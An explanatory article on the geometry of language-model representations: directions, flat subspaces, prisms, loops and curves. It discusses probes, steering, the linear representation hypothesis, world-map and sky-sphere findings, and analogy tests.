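# The Geometry of Meaning in Language Models: Directions, Subspaces, Prisms, Loops and Curves

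## What does it mean for a model's internal vectors to have a shape?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. For each piece it has received, it holds a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions. Researchers who plotted these points found that related meanings often fall into simple arrangements. The months of the year form a ring, cities form something like a map, and the step from France to Paris is similar to the step from Spain to Madrid. The study of these arrangements is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a network's internal numbers how it produces its output. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) notes that this young field has no accepted theory of how these spaces organise meaning.

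The shape is an arrangement of the values of a semantic variable, a property of meaning that can vary, such as tense, month or latitude.

### From text to vectors

A model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a starting vector for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers (GPT-3, a well-known model of 2020, has 96). Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part then transforms each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, an update that Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write as

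$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}},$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector for one token after layer $\ell$. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is an activation.

After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. The score is the inner product of the final activation (after a rescaling step) with a second fixed vector the model holds for that token, called its unembedding. An inner product is calculated by multiplying two vectors number by number and adding up the results. It is positive when the vectors point in broadly the same direction, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. A standard function, the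 softmax, then turns the scores into probabilities.

A shape can appear in the unembeddings or in the activations. Unembeddings are a fixed table with one point per token. Activations depend on the layer and the surrounding text. "Monday" has the same unembedding in a sentence about a meeting as in one about a stock market crash, but its activations differ. To get one point per weekday, researchers average each day's activations over many examples and call the average a centroid. A shape found in the unembeddings may not appear in the activations, or vice versa. Lombardo and colleagues found that activations in the earlier layers line up poorly with the unembeddings, even where a fitted map can already recover the next token from those activations.

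Elhage and colleagues give a good reason to study the shape that a model's vectors form rather than their individual numbers. The residual stream has no privileged axes. If you rotate every vector in it, and rotate all the matrices that act on it to match, the model behaves exactly as before. The seventeenth number in an activation therefore has no special significance. The rotation preserves the distances and angles between the vectors, which define their shape.

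### A line, a square and a triangle

Take four vectors of four numbers each:

$$a=(1,1,1,1),\quad b=(1,1,-1,-1),\quad c=(-1,-1,-1,-1),\quad d=(-1,-1,1,1).$$

Nothing about these lists looks square. But work out the inner product of every pair, each vector with itself included, and put the results in a table. This table is the Gram matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 & -4 & 0\\ 0 & 4 & 0 & -4\\ -4 & 0 & 4 & 0\\ 0 & -4 & 0 & 4\end{pmatrix}$$

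Every distance follows from it, because the squared distance between two vectors $u$ and $v$ is $u\cdot u + v\cdot v - 2\,u\cdot v$. The squared distance from $a$ to $b$ is $4+4-0=8$, and the same holds for $b$ to $c$, $c$ to $d$ and $d$ to $a$. The squared distance from $a$ to $c$ is $4+4+8=16$, and the same holds for $b$ to $d$. The four sides are equal, and so are the two diagonals, whose squared length is twice that of a side, so the points are the corners of a square that lies in a plane within a four-dimensional space.

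The vectors $(2,0,0,0)$, $(0,2,0,0)$, $(-2,0,0,0)$ and $(0,-2,0,0)$ have different coordinates from the previous four but the same Gram matrix, because they form the same square, rotated. The Gram matrix determines an arrangement up to rotation and reflection, and does not depend on the choice of axes, which was arbitrary.

Three points can form a line or a triangle. The pairwise distances between $a$, $(0,0,0,0)$ and $c$ are 2, 2 and 4. The two short distances add up to the long one, so the points lie on a line. The points $(2,0,0,0)$, $(0,2,0,0)$ and $(0,0,2,0)$ form an equilateral triangle because the squared distance between each pair is 8. If the three points are the centroids for past, present and future, the present lies between the other two on the line, but no tense lies between the others in the triangle.

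Before looking for a shape, researchers usually centre the points by subtracting the average of the whole set from each one. This removes what the points have in common (that all seven are weekdays, say) and leaves the distances between them unchanged. Centred vectors add up to zero, so the last one is fixed once the others are known. The three corners of the triangle above pointed along three separate axes, but after centring they span only a plane. In general, $n$ centred points span at most $n-1$ dimensions, so seven weekday centroids span at most six, however many dimensions the model has. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, note more generally that when data have fewer items than measurements, the number of items usually limits the number of dimensions.

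Some low-dimensional structure is therefore guaranteed, even for seven random vectors. The weekday vectors are interesting only if they fit in fewer than six dimensions, or if their arrangement within those dimensions follows the order of the week.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the usual way to check. It finds the direction along which the centred points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variance, and so on, and gives each direction's share of the total variance. In Jolliffe and Cadima's example of nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth, two components account for over 95% of the variation, and the first amounts to overall size. Keeping all the components loses nothing, since the PCA coordinates of a centred set reproduce its Gram matrix in full, as Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) note in *Symmetry in language statistics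 shapes the geometry of model representations*. But a plot keeps only two or three components. A flat plot of the seven weekday centroids would show all the variance if they formed a perfect ring in a plane, but only a third of it if they were all equally far apart, because each of the six components would then hold a sixth.

### Reading and changing an activation

PCA ignores what the points stand for, whereas a linear probe starts from labels. Researchers collect activations for, say, several thousand place names, fit a linear function that predicts latitude from the activation, and test it on places left out of the fitting. A good score means that a weighted sum of the activation's components can recover latitude. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) stresses that this does not show that the model ever computes that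 sum.

A feature is a property of the input that the activation encodes, such as latitude here. In the simplest picture, each feature has its own direction, a line through the space, and the position along that line is the feature's strength. But a space has room for only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, and a model probably has to store far more features than that. The superposition hypothesis is that the directions overlap slightly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, explains that this can work when features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from any given input, because the interference between them is then rare and small enough for a nonlinear decoder to suppress. Packing directions together can also create shapes. In the small networks of *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), features in superposition formed triangles, pentagons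 and tetrahedra. The training data were synthetic, so those shapes had nothing to do with meaning, and the paper left open how far the result applies to real language models.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to undo superposition. An SAE is a second, smaller network that learns a dictionary with more directions than the space has dimensions, and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few entries from it. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activation and the amount of dictionary activity used to produce it. Each entry is a straight direction, so curved structure is awkward to describe with an SAE. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) lists both SAEs and linear probes among the methods that miss important non-linear structure.

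None of these methods touches the model while it runs. Patching does. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy an activation from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes. In an illustration by Ferrando and colleagues, a patch flips the model's answer from Italy to France. The patch can also be confined to a subspace, a flat space of a few dimensions inside the full one:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h - Ph + P\tilde h.$$

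Here $h$ is the original activation, $\tilde h$ is the activation from the other run, and $P$ is the operation that keeps only the part of a vector lying in the subspace. The part of $h$ outside the subspace stays the same. If the answer still changes in the expected way, something in those few dimensions affects the answer.

Steering moves an activation by a chosen amount, most simply by adding a multiple of some direction, $h + \alpha u$. For example, subtracting a "positive sentiment" direction can make a model write negative text. Unlike a patch, which normally inserts a value the model produced on another input, steering can move an activation to a position that no text would produce. An odd result may then reflect the unusual position more than the concept.

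### Five arrangements

The five arrangements below account for most of the reported shapes. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, mention directions, subspaces, loops and prisms in a single list. Karkada and colleagues likewise group prisms and loops with rippled curves and with maps that a linear probe can decode. (Both papers trace such shapes to statistics of which words appear near each other.)

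| Example variable | Arrangement | What it claims about storage |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, from negative to positive | Direction | A single number, the position along one line, holds the value. |
| Latitude and longitude of cities | Flat subspace | A few numbers hold the value, and a straight move on the map is a straight move in the space. |
| Countries and their capitals | Prism: one set of points repeated at a constant offset | The relation is the same vector for every pair, so the model could add it to any country to reach the capital. |
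| Months of the year | Loop | An angle holds the value, and December is next to January. |
| Years of history, or the number of characters in a line | Rippled curve: one line that bends through several dimensions | Position along the curve holds the value. Neighbouring values are similar, and the bends keep distant ones apart. |

The same vectors can have more than one of these shapes. A loop has to lie in some subspace, so the months can occupy a plane and form a loop within it. A curve through several dimensions can have a direction along which its values run roughly in order, and a linear probe will then succeed without revealing the bends. Shapes can also combine. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) describes earlier work that found whole numbers on a generalised helix, which repeats with several periods as it advances. The general term, which also covers shapes beyond curves,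 is representation manifold, a smooth curve or surface in activation space whose positions correspond to values of a variable. A sphere for positions in the night sky would be one.

### Present, used, meaningful

"The model represents weekdays as a circle" sounds like one claim. It contains three, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the shape is present, meaning that in a given model, at a given layer and for given prompts, the centroids for the seven days lie around a ring in the order of the week. Researchers can settle this with Gram matrices, PCA and probes, provided they also check what unrelated points look like under the same analysis.

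A stronger claim is that the model uses the shape. Suppose a prompt asks which day comes two days after Monday, and researchers move only the activation's position in the plane of the ring, from Monday's place to Thursday's. If the model uses the ring, its answer should change from Wednesday to Saturday. A ring can be present even if the answer doesn't change. It might be a by-product of how people write about weekdays, while the model gets its answers from something else in the activation. Nava and Wyart similarly think that the arrangements they study may be useful for function but do not exist because of it. Even if the answer does change to Saturday, the model may not be using the order of the days, because the same change would occur if it treated the seven positions as separate labels.

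The strongest claim is that every point on the shape stands for a value of the variable. For days of the week, researchers have only seven centroids and draw the smooth ring through them. A point halfway between Monday and Tuesday might represent midnight or a text that leaves the day uncertain, or it might lie in a meaningless region where the model's activations never fall. The variable itself sometimes suggests what to expect. A point between the centroids for 1990 and 1991 could represent the summer of 1990, but a line of text cannot contain forty-one and a half characters, so it is unclear what a point between 41 and 42 would represent. Pierucci and colleagues point out that one can locate a structure in a model, manipulate it and predict the effects, and still not know what it represents. To find out about the gaps between centroids, researchers have to place activations there and observe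 what the model does.

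## When is a meaning stored as a direction or a flat subspace?

A direction is the simplest of the reported shapes. The idea that models generally store meanings as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis, and *Toy Models of Superposition* popularised it in 2022. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 16 papers that had used the phrase by the end of 2023 and 612 by the end of 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method and do not test it.

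### Two claims under one name

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, split the hypothesis into two claims. One is that every feature is one-dimensional, so that a single number gives its value. The other is that an activation is a sparse sum of features:

$$h = b + \sum_i x_i w_i .$$

Here $w_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, $x_i$ is its strength (zero for most features in any given text) and $b$ is a constant offset. In a French sentence about a queen, an activation might be the sum of the French, female and royalty directions, each multiplied by its strength.

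The sum can hold even if some features need more than one number. Engels and colleagues replace $x_i w_i$ with $V_i f_i$, where $f_i$ is a short list of numbers and the matrix $V_i$ maps it into a small flat subspace. They dispute only the claim that features are one-dimensional.

Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, acknowledged in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the paper's 2022 definition had conflated the two claims. Olah prefers to call a representation linear if features combine by addition and a more intense feature is a longer vector in the same direction. A feature with several dimensions can meet both conditions, but they restrict its shape. For example, if weekdays form a ring and length stands for intensity, each day lies on its own ray from zero, with a faint Tuesday near zero and a strong one further out, and only a change of angle can change the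 day. A probe for Tuesday alone will therefore find a single direction, even though the week as a whole takes up a plane.

Olah cares more about whether features combine by addition than about how many dimensions each one has. Most interpretability methods need only small changes to handle features with several dimensions, but if features do not combine by addition, researchers have to reopen basic questions such as how to think about a network's weights. Engels and colleagues agree that their features are linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional flat subspace, although an earlier version of their paper was titled *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*.

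The sum also does not specify how later layers recover $x_i$ from $h$. Because the directions overlap, an inner product with $w_i$ also picks up some of the other features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) therefore treats linear storage and linear readability as separate assumptions. It shows that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons even when both assumptions hold.

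### Reading a concept and steering it

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) formalizes the hypothesis for binary concepts, such as male or female. Word pairs that differ only in that respect, such as "king" and "queen" or "actor" and "actress", define the concept. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Gender and English-or-French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" fill all four combinations, but English-or-French and English-or-Russian are not.

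Write $h$ for the final activation and $u(y)$ for the unembedding of word $y$. The score of $y$ is $h\cdot u(y)$, so the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = h\cdot\big(u(\text{queen})-u(\text{king})\big).$$

If the differences for all gender pairs point in the same direction $g$, then the log-odds for each pair equal $h\cdot g$ times a positive number that depends on the pair. This makes $g$ a reading direction for gender.

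Steering may need a different vector from the reading direction $g$. Adding $s$ to $h$ should make "queen" more likely relative to "king" without changing the odds of "King" against "king". So $s\cdot g$ must be positive, and $s\cdot g'$ must be zero for the reading direction $g'$ of every separable concept. Let $g=(1,0)$ for gender and $g'=(1,1)$ for capitalisation. Steering with $g$ would also push the model towards capital letters, since $g\cdot g'=1$. The vector $s=(1,-1)$ avoids this, because $s\cdot g=1$ and $s\cdot g'=0$.

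### Why ordinary angles are arbitrary

The two reading directions in this example are 45 degrees apart, which might suggest that gender and capitalisation are related. Park and colleagues show why such an angle need not mean anything. Take any invertible matrix $A$, and replace every unembedding $u$ with $Au$ and every final activation $h$ with $A^{-\top}h$. The scores do not change, because

$$(A^{-\top}h)\cdot(Au)=h\cdot u .$$

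The training objective depends on these vectors only through the probabilities, so it does not favour one version over another. With

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

$g$ stays at $(1,0)$ and $g'$ moves to $(0,1)$. The two concepts are now perpendicular, and every prediction is the same as before. The steering vector $s$ moves to $(1,0)$, where it coincides with the reading direction. Rotations preserve angles, but they are only a small subset of the transformations that leave predictions unchanged.

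Park and colleagues use the freedom to choose a version in which causally separable concepts are perpendicular. The inner product that achieves this is their causal inner product. In principle one could find it by collecting thousands of concepts and solving for it, but that is impractical. They assume instead that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing whether it is French says almost nothing about whether it is male or female. From this they derive a formula that needs only the table of unembeddings:

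$$\langle g,g'\rangle_C = g^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}(u)^{-1}g',\qquad s=\mathrm{Cov}(u)^{-1}g .$$

$\mathrm{Cov}(u)$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the unembeddings vary across the vocabulary. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which the vocabulary varies a lot. This is equivalent to whitening the space, which means stretching it until the vocabulary varies equally in every direction, and then measuring ordinary angles. The same formula converts a reading direction into a steering vector. Other formulas are possible, because the assumption leaves as many free parameters as the space has dimensions. Park and colleagues set these parameters to the simplest values and say they have no principle for choosing them.

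"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested 27 concepts on Meta's 2023 model LLaMA-2-7B, using between 4 and 63 word pairs per concept. It measured how closely the difference between the two word vectors in each pair lined up with the average direction of the concept's other pairs, with 100,000 random word pairs as a baseline. The concept pairs lined up far better than the random ones for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, such as bus and seats. Most concept directions were also nearly perpendicular to one another under the causal inner product, but those in groups of related concepts, such as verb forms, were not.

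The perpendicularity is weaker evidence than it looks, because two random directions in LLaMA-2-7B's 4,096 dimensions are already nearly perpendicular, typically with a cosine of about 1/64. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* challenges the paper's thesis, and Lee and colleagues cite work which found that whitening can make even random vectors nearly perpendicular. Some of the overlap among verb forms may also come from the choice of word pairs. "Accept" appears in the pairs for both "accepts" and "accepted", and two differences that start from the same word tend to point partly the same way. A comparison between models is more persuasive. Park and colleagues were surprised that the ordinary inner product also made most separable concepts nearly perpendicular in LLaMA-2. In Google's Gemma-2B, only the causal inner product did.

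To test steering, Park and colleagues took 15 prompts that the model was most likely to continue with "king". For the prompt "Long live the", adding the gender vector to the final activation made "queen" the most likely next word, and adding enough of it pushed "king" out of the top five. The odds of "King" against "king" stayed the same. This shows that the formula produces a usable steering vector, but it is only weak evidence about how the network processes gender. The model computes each word's score by taking an inner product with the final activation, so adding the vector there shifts the log-odds between two words by the same amount whatever the prompt.

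The distinction between reading and steering also matters in earlier layers. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that a probe's weights and a steering vector are different kinds of object, even though both are lists of the same length. Under a change of coordinates $A$, a steering vector $v$ becomes $Av$ but probe weights $w$ become $A^{-\top}w$. Researchers who compare the two by cosine, or add probe weights to an activation to steer it, are implicitly choosing an inner product. The choice is especially open inside an attention head, which takes the inner product of a "query" vector from one token and a "key" vector from another. Stretching all the keys along one direction and shrinking all the queries along it to match leaves the output unchanged, so angles between keys are no more meaningful than angles between unembeddings.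 This change does not affect the residual stream, so it does not rule out measuring angles there.

Whether points lie in a flat subspace, and how many dimensions it has, does not depend on the choice of inner product. An invertible linear map always turns a plane into a plane, never into a line or a curved surface. Claims about flatness and dimension are therefore safer than claims about angles, which depend on the inner product.

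### A map of the world

The best-known flat subspace is a map. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract one from Llama-2 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and from the smaller Pythia models, all far weaker than the models of 2026. They ran news headlines and the names of places, people and artworks through each model and saved the activation at the last token of each name or headline. They then fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude, or a date, using ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights.

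The score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average, and it can be negative. These are the scores on held-out names for the 70-billion-parameter model, with those of a small neural network in place of the linear probe for comparison:

| Dataset | Names | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
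|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures, year of death | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books, release date | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| News headlines, publication date | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Larger models scored higher. Asking for the location in the prompt made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered scores considerably. Gurnee and Tegmark took the small gap between the two kinds of probe as strong evidence that models represent space and time linearly, "or at the very least are linearly decodable".

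They also raised the most serious objection themselves. Suppose the model has no map, only a separate direction $e_c$ for membership of each country $c$, all of unit length and perpendicular to one another. A probe with weights

$$w=\sum_c \text{latitude}_c\, e_c$$

would then give every place the latitude of its country's centre. The predictions would look like a map of the world, but the geography would come from the labels used to fit the probe.

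To test this, they left out one country at a time when fitting the probe. They measured the error for each place as the fraction of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the average error was 0.071 when the country was in the fitting data and 0.164 when it was not. The probes usually put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them to ours. They acknowledged that features for membership in a hierarchy of regions, some larger than countries, could produce the same result. Probes also transferred between kinds of place, as leaving out a whole type, such as natural landmarks, raised the error only from 0.113 to 0.147.

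### How much of the map is a list of countries?

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested a simple baseline on the same place names. Predicting the average coordinates of each place's country gives an $R^2$ of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, compared with 0.88 for Llama-2-7B. A high score on this dataset is therefore little evidence that a representation places anything correctly within a country.

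Barenholtz also ran the probes on static word vectors, which record which words tend to appear near each other in a body of text and involve no language model. One set had a vector for each Wikipedia article, so places with the same name had separate vectors. The table below shows the results for places that had an article vector. The within-country column gives the correlation between predicted and true positions after subtracting each country's average.

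| Representation | $R^2$, latitude / longitude | Within-country correlation | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

Most of what the probe decodes is thus available from word co-occurrence. Karkada and colleagues prove that certain word statistics make coordinates linearly decodable. When Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2's activations that a linear function of country membership could predict, the probe's $R^2$ fell to almost zero. When a continent was left out of the fitting data, probes on every representation predicted its coordinates less accurately than a constant guess at the continent's average position.

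The map still holds more than a list of countries. Llama-2's median error is less than a third of the article vectors' median error. A new probe, fitted to the activations after removing country membership, still ordered places within countries with a correlation of about 0.5. The activations seem to arrange places coarsely by country, with a blurred local map inside each one. Gurnee and Tegmark had guessed at a similar structure, a hierarchical mesh in which the model represents each place by its nearest reference points at several scales.

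Evidence that models use the map is thin. Gurnee and Tegmark found individual neurons whose weights lined up with the probe's directions and whose activity tracked location or date. Setting one such neuron to zero in Llama-2-7B hurt predictions most where the next word was "Europe". Fixing a date neuron at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a famous song, a film and a book. These neurons affect what the model writes about places and dates, but this doesn't show that the model uses latitude and longitude. Testing that would require moving an activation across the map, say from Paris to Lagos, and checking whether answers about distances and neighbours change to match. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, intervened on spatial representations in the older models DeBERTa and GPT-Neo, and report effects on next-word prediction and on a task that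 needs geographic information.

Engels and colleagues give latitude and longitude as an example of a plane that splits into two independent one-dimensional features, unlike the irreducible loops they found for weekdays and months. But longitude is circular, so places at 179 degrees east and 179 degrees west are neighbours even though they lie at opposite edges of a flat map. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) tested whether embeddings capture this loop and found signs that they do, with a correlation of 0.93 in one test.

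### The night sky as a sphere

The night sky is a better test for curvature, because star positions cover a whole sphere. *Sky sphere representation in language models* studies seven open models of 32 to 235 billion parameters, using 188 objects: 85 bright stars, the 88 constellations and 15 galaxies, nebulae and clusters. The researchers put each object into 25 prompts about its neighbours, such as "the closest constellation to X is", and took the activation at the last token. They reduced the activations to a few principal components and fitted a linear map from these to the object's position on a unit sphere in three dimensions. They tested the map by leaving out one object at a time, fitting the map to the rest and predicting the missing object's position.

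In all but one model, the predictions at the best layers accounted for 65 to 85 percent of the variance. Their median angular error was 12 to 21 degrees, compared with 90 degrees for random guesses. A typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees. In many of the models, only the contrast between stars and constellations stood out more strongly than sky position among the principal components.

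The researchers then tested whether the arrangement was a sphere, since a flat star chart would look similar over much of its area. They modelled the squared distances between objects' average activations as a weighted sum of the distances along each coordinate of a sphere and each coordinate of a chart. Right ascension, the sky's version of longitude, distinguishes a chart from a sphere because it jumps from 360 degrees to zero at one edge. The weight on right ascension was zero or negative, so the leading components did not contain a flat chart. The activations also did not encode how far away the stars are. Distance from the centre of the sphere depended mostly on the type of object, with constellations further out than stars. This is close to the arrangement Olah described, in which angle carries the meaning and length can represent something else.

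The objection about countries applies here too. Even when Betelgeuse is left out, its constellation Orion is still in the fitting data, so a model that links the two could place the star correctly without any sphere. Leaving out whole regions of the sky would be a harder test. The activations also come from the point where the model is about to name a neighbour, so they may partly reflect that name. With more general prompts, such as "the temperature of X is", the sphere almost disappeared from the leading components.

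The study does not test whether models use the sphere, and the researchers leave open what it is for. One result suggests that models do not need it to give coordinates. When asked for coordinates directly, the models that reason before answering placed most stars and other non-constellation objects within one degree, far more precisely than any position decoded from the sphere. One of these models, gpt-oss-120b, placed over 70 percent of objects within one degree, although it was the only model in which the sphere barely appeared.

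### What a linear probe can miss

Linear functions can recover a position on the sphere because the sphere sits inside a flat three-dimensional subspace and each of the position's three coordinates is a linear function of the activation. The objects still lie on a curved surface. The same can happen with a single variable. If each value $t$ from $-2$ to $2$ is stored at the point $(t,t^2)$, a probe that reads the first coordinate recovers $t$ with an $R^2$ of 1, even though the points lie on a parabola.

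The difference matters for steering. The straight line from the point for $-2$ to the point for $2$ passes through $(0,4)$. The probe outputs 0 there, but the model's point for 0 is $(0,0)$, and no text would produce an activation at $(0,4)$. Comparing linear with nonlinear probes, as Gurnee and Tegmark did, cannot detect the bend, because the linear probe is already perfect. A probe can also recover the number of characters in a line of text, although those counts lie on a rippled curve.

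In an extreme case, each of $n$ values has its own perpendicular direction, so the points form a simplex and have no order. A probe can still fit any numbers to them, including the right labels in shuffled order. Testing the probe on new examples of the same values will not reveal the lack of order, but testing it on values left out of training will, because the probe has no information about their directions.

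A low probe score can also mislead, because the model may encode the same information linearly in different terms. Lee and colleagues recall a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, which encoded pieces as "mine" or "yours" rather than black or white. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62 to 75 percent of the time, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move were right 99 percent of the time.

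### Where the hypothesis stands

The strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all features as directions, is false. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples that include circles for weekdays and months in language models and concentric layers for token position in a small recurrent network. The weak version, that networks represent some features as directions, has plenty of support, but no counterexample can refute it because it is consistent with other features being represented differently.

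Lee and colleagues propose to replace both with narrower claims, each about one model, one place in the network, one feature and one set of texts. In that setting, a feature $y$ is linearly represented if, for some $W$ and $b$, $Wh+b$ predicts $y$ with an average error below a tolerance fixed in advance. That the model uses the feature is a separate claim, which needs an intervention to test. The narrower form makes the hypothesis testable, but it defines "linearly represented" as "linearly decodable". The parabola passes the test, and so does the simplex if the texts contain only values the probe was trained on. Claiming that the values lie on a straight line therefore still requires examining how they are arranged.

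The survey also identifies a mismatch between theory and experiment. The mathematical results, including those of Park and colleagues, apply to the last layer, where an activation is multiplied by the unembeddings. Experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and most of the reported non-linear shapes come from the last layer. Lee and colleagues list the reason for this mismatch as an open problem.

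## What is a prism, and do models use it to complete analogies?

If the step from "man" to "woman" is the same vector as the step from "king" to "queen", the four words are the corners of a parallelogram, and you can calculate any one from the other three. The psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson already used this idea in 1973, as Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) recount in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*. They treated concepts as points in a mental space and solved problems such as "rat is to pig as goat is to what?" by completing the parallelogram.

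Tomas Mikolov and colleagues made the idea famous in 2013 with word2vec, a method that learns one fixed vector per word from the words that appear near it. To answer "$a$ is to $b$ as $c$ is to what?", they calculated $b-a+c$ and chose the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the result. For example, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gave "queen".

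### From a parallelogram to a prism

A prism applies the same offset to more items. Take the points for several countries, in whatever arrangement they have, and shift a copy of the whole set by one fixed vector. If the copies land on the capitals, the edges from each country to its capital are all parallel and equally long. Karkada and colleagues use the word "prism" without defining it, and cite Mikolov, Park and Merullo for it. The constant offset is what those works have in common, so it is the natural reading. (They also cite a proof that parallelograms arise when a few nearly independent attributes drive which words appear together.)

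Three countries and their capitals make six points, which can span five dimensions after centring. If they form a prism, they span at most three: two for the triangle of countries and one for the offset from country to capital. A prism is also stricter than Park and colleagues' definition of a concept, in which the differences between paired words must be parallel but can vary in length. In a prism, those differences must also be equal in length.

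However, a prism, like a flat subspace, does not depend on the choice of inner product, because an invertible linear map $A$ turns every copy of the offset $v$ into the same vector $Av$. The usual test for a prism uses cosines, so its result can change with the inner product.

Here is a perfect prism, with an offset of $(0,0,5)$:

| Country | Position | Capital | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | (0,0,0) | Warsaw | (0,0,5) |
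| China | (4,0,0) | Beijing | (4,0,5) |
| France | (0,3,0) | Paris | (0,3,5) |

Warsaw minus Poland plus China is

$$(0,0,5)-(0,0,0)+(4,0,0)=(4,0,5),$$

which is exactly Beijing.

If we tilt one edge so that Beijing is at $(4,4,3)$, it is still 5 units from China. The sum is still $(4,0,5)$, which now misses Beijing by $\sqrt{4^2+2^2}\approx 4.5$. The nearest word to the sum is Warsaw, at 4 units, but Warsaw is one of the words in the question. If the test excludes those words, Beijing is nearest, ahead of Paris at 5 units, and the answer counts as correct even though the two offsets are 53 degrees apart. Ranking the words by cosine gives the same result.

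### What an analogy test rewards

The standard test excludes the words in the question from the possible answers. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, checked how much this exclusion affects the results, using word2vec vectors and Mikolov's own set of analogies, which has 14 categories. With every word allowed, the nearest word to $b-a+c$ was $c$ itself ("king" in the question about the king) in 93 percent of cases and $b$ in another 5 percent.

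Linzen then tried baselines that kept the exclusion but did not add the offset. Returning the nearest neighbour of $c$ was right for 70 percent of the plurals, because words like "banana" and "bananas" are already close together. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it was still right for 45 percent of them. Over all categories, though, the full method scored 60 percent, 36 points more than the nearest neighbour. A constant offset should work equally well in both directions, but accuracy on common capitals was 90 percent from capital to country and only 53 percent from country to capital. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, restates that the method's accuracy depends heavily on how close together the words in the question already are.

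A little algebra explains this. Let $o$ be the offset from $a$ to $b$, and $o'$ the offset from $c$ to the correct answer $d$. Apart from the lengths of the vectors, the score of $d$ is

$$(c+o)\cdot d = c\cdot d + o\cdot o' + o\cdot c .$$

Only $o\cdot o'$ compares the two offsets. The term $c\cdot d$ measures how similar a country is to its own capital, and $o\cdot c$ is the same for every candidate answer. *Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020) derived this decomposition and found that $c\cdot d$ was the largest of the three terms in word2vec.

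Comparing the offsets directly does not solve the problem either. If the countries are in one region and the capitals are in another, far away, a step from any country to any capital points in roughly the same direction. In the perfect prism above, the mismatched steps from Poland to Beijing and from China to Warsaw have a cosine of 0.22. Raising the capitals from height 5 to height 50 increases the cosine to 0.99. Two distant clusters can therefore look like a prism even if each country's position within its cluster is unrelated to its capital's position within the other.

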